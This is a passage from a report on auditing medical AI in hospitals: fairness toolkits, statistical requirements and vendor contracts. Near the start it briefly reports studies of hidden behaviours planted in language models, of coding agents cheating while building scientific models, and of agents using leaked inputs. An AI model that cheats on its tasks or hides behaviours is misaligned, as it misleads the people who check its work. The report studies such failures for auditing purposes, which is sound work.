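Wang and colleagues knew which cases would trigger the bias, so they gave the agent a better start than a hospital could. An agent's success can also depend on how researchers plant a fault. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 general language models. Behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations. Faults that arise by accident in ordinary training could be harder or easier to find than either.

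### Counting false findings

Every model in Wang and colleagues' audit was biased, so the results can't show how often the agent would report a bias in an unbiased model. Most models may not have the fault being checked for, in which case most of the agent's reports could be false alarms, as can happen when a detector flags a rare condition.

Two studies outside medicine include checks for false findings. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditing agents looked for cheating by other agents that were building scientific models. Auditing agents from three companies all flagged the five runs with known cheating, and none flagged any of 40 other runs. Five cases are too few to show that the auditors rarely miss cheating, because an auditor that missed 30% of it would still have a 17% chance of catching all five.

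*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test that can include many more planted errors. Claude models insert false claims into research records, and GPT-5.6 labels every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers know which claims are false, so a program can count missed errors and false alarms. The paper also describes a trial of whether expert reviewers find more errors with an audit agent's help. A similar trial with hospital staff would address the largest gap in the evidence for ModelAuditor.

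For some faults, a fixed rule may work better than an agent's judgement. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that build models to predict deaths in hospital. Inputs such as a patient's total length of stay improve a model's score on past records but are unknown at admission. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash each used such inputs in all 10 runs without an explicit rule against them, and in none of the 10 runs in which they were told to predict at admission.

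Bao and colleagues wrote a program that catches leaks by checking when each input becomes available. It rejects derived inputs whose source is undocumented, and renaming an input doesn't bypass the check. In tests, it caught the leaks planted in flawed models and passed a sound model built to expert standards. Independent experts have not yet validated its rules.

Agents may also be better at repairing a fault that someone has named than at finding one. Zhao, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, asked a coding agent to build a model that detects collapsed lungs without relying on chest drains. The agent ran 30 rounds of training of up to 40 minutes each. Among other changes, it balanced the training films so that drains were no longer more common in patients with a collapsed lung.

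The share of false alarms on films with a drain was 31%, compared with 60% for a model trained without these changes. The correlation between the model's score and the presence of a drain, after allowing for the diagnosis, was 0.26 rather than 0.48. These figures are approximate because another AI model identified the drains. Zhao and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that the agent could find an unknown shortcut on its own.

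## What an accessible auditing tool would need to provide

People who audit AI have hundreds of tools, but few help with the slowest parts of the work. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, counting checklists and statements of principle as well as software, and interviewed 35 people who audit AI or build tools for auditing it.

### What auditors say they lack

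| Purpose of the tools | Number |
|---|---|
| Setting standards, such as principles and checklists | 184 |
| Measuring performance | 116 |
| Finding possible harms | 43 |
| Collecting data | 42 |
| Campaigning for change after an audit | 13 |
| Giving auditors access to a company's models or data | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

The rows add up to more than 390, so some tools probably appear in more than one row. The paper also gives slightly different counts elsewhere, but the pattern is the same.

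Most of the tools for setting standards are documents, and only 8% include any code or data. Only two of the tools for measuring performance support qualitative analysis, which would include reading through a model's errors. A radiologist noticed the problem with chest drains this way.

Ojewale and colleagues found no tools for cleaning or managing audit data. Yet an auditor at a government agency told them that "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables are" and how they fit together. Other auditors wanted standards specific to their field, methods that outsiders could check, and data that the audited company did not control. Many had built their own tools or adapted existing ones. Ojewale and colleagues also cite a survey of 152 auditors in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit.

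These findings may not apply fully to hospitals. The researchers recruited interviewees largely through their own contacts, at employers such as technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. None of the employers they list is a hospital. Unlike most of these auditors, a hospital already holds the patient data, but it is less likely to employ professional AI auditors.

There is little research on how hospital staff use audit software. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* reports 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts about what clinicians should know about a model. The interviewers showed them a model card and two other kinds of documentation. Interviews like these can help someone design an audit report, but they can't show whether a clinician would run the audit correctly. Johnson and colleagues' experiment comes closer,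 because it had computer science students interpret a tool's output, but nobody seems to have repeated it with hospital analysts.

### Five tools a hospital could consider

**Fairlearn** is a free Python library that compares a model's performance across patient groups. The user supplies the correct answers, the model's outputs and each patient's group. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* recommends checking combinations of groups too, but the user has to choose them. Version 0.14.0 came out in June 2026, according to the *fairlearn* page on piwheels, a software index.

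Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* explains that the library measures uncertainty by randomly redrawing the patients, as RISED does. In a worked example with 18 records, the model flagged 71% of a group of seven, and that share ranged from 50% to 89% across the middle 68% of redraws. Fairlearn's developers warn that overlapping intervals don't show that two groups are equal.

This method can fail badly in small groups. If the detector finds all 10 collapsed lungs in a group, every redraw also gives a sensitivity of 100%, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval would run from 72% to 100%.

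**Aequitas** does a similar job. According to PyPI's *Aequitas*, it needs a table with one row per patient, containing the correct answer, the model's score and at least one group the patient belongs to. It then calculates each group's error rates. The package page doesn't mention confidence intervals, and the built-in datasets aren't medical. Snyk's *aequitas* dates the latest version to January 2024.

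**Seismometer** is Epic's free software for testing a model on a hospital's own data. It produces an interactive report with standard performance charts, results for each group recorded in the data, and the time between a prediction and the predicted event. Version 0.5.0 added support for ordinary spreadsheet-style files, according to Epic's *Changelog*. Epic warns that updates before version 1 may break existing setups.

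Someone still has to prepare the data and write configuration files. Epic's *User Guide* also recommends that only experts who know the model and its clinical context use the fairness audit. Even the defaults require some expertise. When Seismometer combines the scores from a hospital stay, it takes the highest unless the user chooses otherwise. This resembles the per-patient method that may have made Epic's sepsis model look better than it was at Tufts.

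**MedPerf** comes from MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities. Each hospital keeps its data and runs a copy of the model. MLCommons says the participants then share only the combined results. It has added a browser interface that makes these shared tests easier to set up. IT Brief New Zealand reports that one model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another.

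**Ahavi** gives developers and researchers access to de-identified records from UPMC's hospitals in Pennsylvania. The records come from more than 80 data sources, according to UPMC Enterprises (2025), and UPMC uses Ahavi to test AI products on its own patients' data before deployment. UPMC Enterprises' *Ahavi* advertises datasets in as little as four weeks and lists 41 million radiology documents. These are probably reports, so Ahavi may not have the images that a collapsed-lung detector needs.

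UPMC Enterprises' brochure *Enabling Scientific Advancements in Health Care through Real World Data and Analytics* (February 2025) names hospital systems among Ahavi's users, but the product page no longer does. For a hospital elsewhere, testing on Ahavi would be like testing at a shared laboratory and wouldn't replace local validation.

### Requirements for access and data

The steps of an audit suggest eleven requirements for a tool that ordinary hospital staff could use. A developer could test the tool against each requirement before release and publish the results.

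An accessible auditing tool should work without the model's code, because hospitals rarely get it from vendors. The tool should accept a file of the model's outputs and, for stress tests, create altered images that staff can submit to the vendor's product. Some products return only flags, so the developer could test the tool by giving it flags without scores. It should still calculate sensitivity and specificity, and explain that it can't calculate the AUROC or calibration.

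**The tool would need to run inside the hospital's systems.** Sending films elsewhere usually requires removing patients' identities and negotiating an agreement. To test this, IT staff would block the internet connection and run a complete audit. ModelAuditor would fail as published because it relies on an outside language model, but a hospital could substitute one that runs on its own computers.

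An accessible auditing tool would need to read common record and image formats, including DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and OMOP for health records. Data extraction took 80 of the 438 hours in the hypothetical hospital's audit. The developer should test the tool at a hospital that played no part in building it, and add 50 awkward cases, such as duplicate exams and blood results in unusual units. The test should measure how many staff hours are needed and how many cases the tool mishandles without a warning.

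An accessible tool should reduce the need for expert labelling, because radiologists' time makes up about half the cost of the hypothetical audit. To test this, the developer can take 5,000 films that a panel has already read, hide the labels and let the tool request 500 of them. If the 500 films were chosen at random, the confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 0.60 to 0.98. The tool's interval should be much narrower and, over many repetitions, should contain the sensitivity measured on all 5,000 films at least 95% of the time.

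### Requirements for finding failures

**An accessible tool would need to report uncertainty intervals and warn when there are too few cases.** Seismometer's fairness audit shows why. It divides each group's result by that of the largest group and, by default, marks a ratio below 0.8 or above 1.25 as out of bounds. If sensitivity is 0.90 in the largest group, a smaller group is out of bounds when its sensitivity is below 0.72.

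Suppose a group has 10 collapsed lungs and the detector's true sensitivity there is also 0.90. Chance alone would put the group out of bounds 7% of the time. With 20 independent groups of this size, there is a 77% chance of at least one false warning. If the true sensitivity were only 0.60, the group would still be within bounds 17% of the time. With 100 collapsed lungs, the chance of missing this drop in sensitivity falls to about 1%.

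In Epic's example configuration, Seismometer leaves out groups with fewer than 10 members. But if 2% of films show a collapsed lung, a group of 10 films would usually contain none.

Whether a group is within bounds also depends on the measure. A group with a sensitivity of 0.75 would be within bounds, since its ratio to the largest group's 0.90 is 0.83. But the detector misses 25% of collapses in that group and 10% in the largest one, so comparing miss rates would put the group far out of bounds.

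To test this requirement, the developer could simulate groups of different sizes with known sensitivities. About 95% of the tool's intervals should contain the true sensitivity, even in groups with 10 positive cases. If an interval is too wide to support a decision, the tool should mark the result as inconclusive and estimate how many more cases the hospital needs.

**Search for unrecorded subgroups.** Fairlearn, Aequitas and Seismometer compare only the groups that the user supplies, and G-AUDIT needs recorded attributes. A developer can test a search tool without retraining any model:

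1. Take a file of real results and choose a recorded feature that is visible on the films, such as a pacemaker.
2. Among patients with that feature, change half of the detector's correct flags into misses.
3. Delete the column that records the feature, then run the tool.

The tool passes if someone can use its description to pick out the affected films in a new set.

**Simulated changes should match real ones.** One of Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees warned that altered inputs "might not be realistic combinations of features" for actual users. In Stammel and colleagues' X-ray experiments, ordinary alterations such as blur poorly predicted the effect of a different manufacturer's machine. The developer should have the tool forecast a model's performance at several new hospitals, then measure its actual performance there. The forecasts should at least be more accurate than assuming that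 performance will stay the same.

### Requirements for the report and repeat audits

**An accessible tool would need to calculate every plain-language statement from the results.** ModelAuditor's melanoma summary greatly understated how many cancers the classifier would miss. People make such mistakes too. Epic's guide describes a calibration curve that plots observed rates against predicted risks, but it says that points above the diagonal mean the model predicts more cases than exist. Those points actually mean the model predicts too few, so a hospital that followed the guide could correct its risks in the wrong direction.

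An ordinary program could insert results into fixed sentences, such as "The detector missed 10 of 100 collapsed lungs". The developer would check these sentences by feeding in invented results, including extreme ones, and confirming that every number and comparison in the text changed correctly.

The tool should produce **a repeatable specification** that another analyst can use with the same data to get the same numbers. It should record the model's version, the threshold, the rules for including films, the patient groups and the version of the audit software. It should also write out the default settings. Seismometer's default fairness threshold changed in version 0.5.0, so an audit that relied on the default could have produced a different verdict after the upgrade.

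Vendors can change a model without telling the hospital, so an auditing tool needs to detect updates and re-run the audit. It could resubmit the same 50 films every week. An ordinary image detector should give each film the same score every time, so a different score would suggest that someone had updated the model or altered the way films reach it. The tool should then repeat the full comparison and count changed decisions separately for films with and without a collapsed lung. To test this, the developer would swap the model's version without warning and measure how long the tool took to detect the change.

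**The tool would need known rates of missed and false findings.** The developer can plant failures and count how many the tool misses. If it finds 80 of 100, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 71% to 87%. To measure false findings, the developer can shuffle the detector's misses among the films with a collapsed lung, and its false alarms among the films without one. Any differences between groups are then due to chance, so any group the tool reports is a false finding. If the tool reports no groups in 300 shuffled files, its false-finding rate is probably below 1% per audit.

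To interpret a report, a hospital needs to know how often the tool detects real failure modes and how often it reports false ones. Suppose the tool checks 30 possible failure modes, of which three are real. If it finds 80% of the real ones and wrongly reports 10% of the others, it will report about five on average, fewer than half of them real.

### How existing tools compare

"Yes" in the table means the tool's documentation or paper describes the function, not that anyone has shown it works in hospitals. "Depends" means the platform's users have to supply the function themselves.

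| Requirement | Fairlearn | Aequitas | Seismometer | MedPerf | Ahavi | RISED | G-AUDIT | ModelAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Depends | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Runs inside the hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | UPMC only | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Reads clinical formats | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Reduces labelling | No | No | No | Depends | Depends | No | No | No |
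| Intervals and warnings | Partly | No | Partly | Depends | Depends | Yes | Partly | No |
| Unrecorded subgroups | No | No | No | Depends | Depends | No | No | No |
| Realistic changes | No | No | No | Uses real sites | Depends | No | No | Partly |
| Statements calculated from results | No | No | Partly | Depends | Depends | Partly | No | No |
| Repeatable specification | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Depends | Partly | Partly | Partly |

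The table leaves out two requirements that would not distinguish the tools. None of the tools seems to detect an unannounced update, although staff can re-run most of them by hand after an update, and Seismometer can compare an old and a new score against the same outcome. None appears to have published its rates of missed and false findings in hospital audits either.

Some gaps would be easy to close. EquiBoots' *Bootstrap Estimate Evaluation* describes a free library that already adds confidence intervals and significance tests to comparisons between groups. A tool that could read clinical formats and reduce labelling would save hospitals more time, but those features are harder to build.

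Combining several tools would still leave a hospital with the kind of custom work that an accessible tool should remove. The hospital could use Seismometer to draw the threshold charts, Fairlearn to compare groups and Domino to look for hidden groups, but someone would have to prepare the data for each tool and reconcile the results.

### Whether an easy tool would make hospitals less safe

The main objection to an easy tool is that hospitals would trust it too much. Ojewale and colleagues warn of "audit washing", the use of an audit to make a bad practice look legitimate. They also found that popularity is a poor guide to quality. The most popular performance tool in their GitHub data was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. They cite critics who argue that SHAP is easy to misuse and that explanation methods like it can create false confidence.

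Supporters can reply that most hospitals would otherwise run a weaker check, or none. Whether the tool helps therefore depends on what it replaces. Suppose that 100 hospitals are each about to deploy a detector that is unsafe for their patients. An informal check catches 20% of these detectors, the easy tool 60% and a full audit 90%. At first, 70 hospitals use informal checks and 30 do full audits:

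| What the hospitals do | Unsafe detectors that reach patients |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the tool | 59 |
| Only the 70 with informal checks switch to it | 31 |
| All 100 switch to it | 40 |

All these rates are invented, but they illustrate why the tool does the most good when hospitals that already run full audits keep running them. If fewer than about 43 of the 100 hospitals had relied on informal checks, switching all 100 to the tool would let more unsafe detectors through than before.

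A passing result could also make staff less careful. In the second row, each unsafe detector that passed would have to do almost twice as much harm as before to cancel out the benefit.

The surveys of local testing suggest that many hospitals, especially independent ones, would benefit from an accessible auditing tool. UPMC Enterprises reports that the main barriers to adopting AI were shortages of resources, time and specialists, which would also make a full audit difficult.

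The reply therefore seems stronger than the objection, as long as the tool catches clearly more problems than an informal check. No existing tool has been shown to do this in hospitals. The objection would also be stronger if accreditors accepted the tool's report as sufficient proof of local testing, because careful hospitals would have a reason to do less.

The design of the audit report can reduce the risk. Bellibatlu and colleagues defend RISED's pass and fail verdicts because a continuous score can obscure whether a model met a limit. This is a good reason to give a verdict on each measure, but a single overall pass would hide the checks that were inconclusive or that nobody ran, so the report should list those checks first.

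### Requirements that conflict

**Simplicity and context.** Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees wanted ready-made templates but also found general ones too vague. A tool with no settings could test a detector for the wrong use, while one with 50 settings would need an expert to run it. One interviewee suggested that regulators divide their guidance into what companies "must", "should" and "could" do. A tool could similarly include a few checks that nobody can switch off, such as counting missing films and giving intervals for its results. It could then choose further tests based on the user's answers to a few questions about the intended use, and experts could add their own.

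**An accessible tool would need to check more subgroups with less labelling.** An enriched set that is large enough to estimate overall sensitivity may contain too few collapsed lungs from any one group. Checking more subgroups also produces more false findings, which radiologists have to read more films to rule out. Radiologists could label a small set first, then spend their remaining time on the few groups that look worst.

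An auditing tool needs known error rates, but if it runs only inside hospitals to protect patient privacy, its developer won't learn which findings were wrong. Hospitals could send back counts of right and wrong findings without any patient data, much as MedPerf's participants share results. Small counts could still identify patients, so the tool would have to combine or withhold them.

Vendors don't want to hand over their models, and hospitals don't want to hand over their records. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes BeeKeeperAI, a company whose product acts as a secure go-between. Its first use was to test heart failure models on data from Mount Sinai and Morehouse. This protects both sides, but it adds another company that the hospital has to trust and perhaps pay.

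### What needs contracts or rules

Software can't make a vendor cooperate. Before buying a model, the hospital needs written agreement on several points:

- access to a test copy, with permission to submit altered cases
- notice of every update, and a version number attached to every output
- copies of the model's past scores
- the right to share results with other hospitals, including bad ones

The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), written for doctors without deep technical knowledge, covers some of these needs. It recommends asking how the vendor will announce updates, whether the hospital must approve them, and who is responsible for monitoring. It also treats a claim of "no notable biases" as a warning sign if the vendor provides no results for subgroups. But the guide is built around model cards, and the federal rule that requires them is about to end.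 Doctors could still ask the guide's questions, but vendors would have less reason to answer them.

Access that depends on a company's goodwill can also disappear. Ojewale and colleagues describe how, in 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were auditing its advertising. A hospital that publishes an unflattering result has more leverage than those researchers did because it pays the vendor, but it may depend on the same vendor for its patient records.

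Some problems need rules that apply to everyone. Several of the people Ojewale and colleagues interviewed wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their AI systems, including versions, intended uses and past audit results. The researchers found no registry where auditors could publish their reports. CHAI told Fierce Healthcare that it would not require participants in its testing programme to publish their results. If publication remains voluntary, vendors will probably publish mostly good results, and a hospital looking up a detector will be unlikely to find the failures that other hospitals have already discovered.
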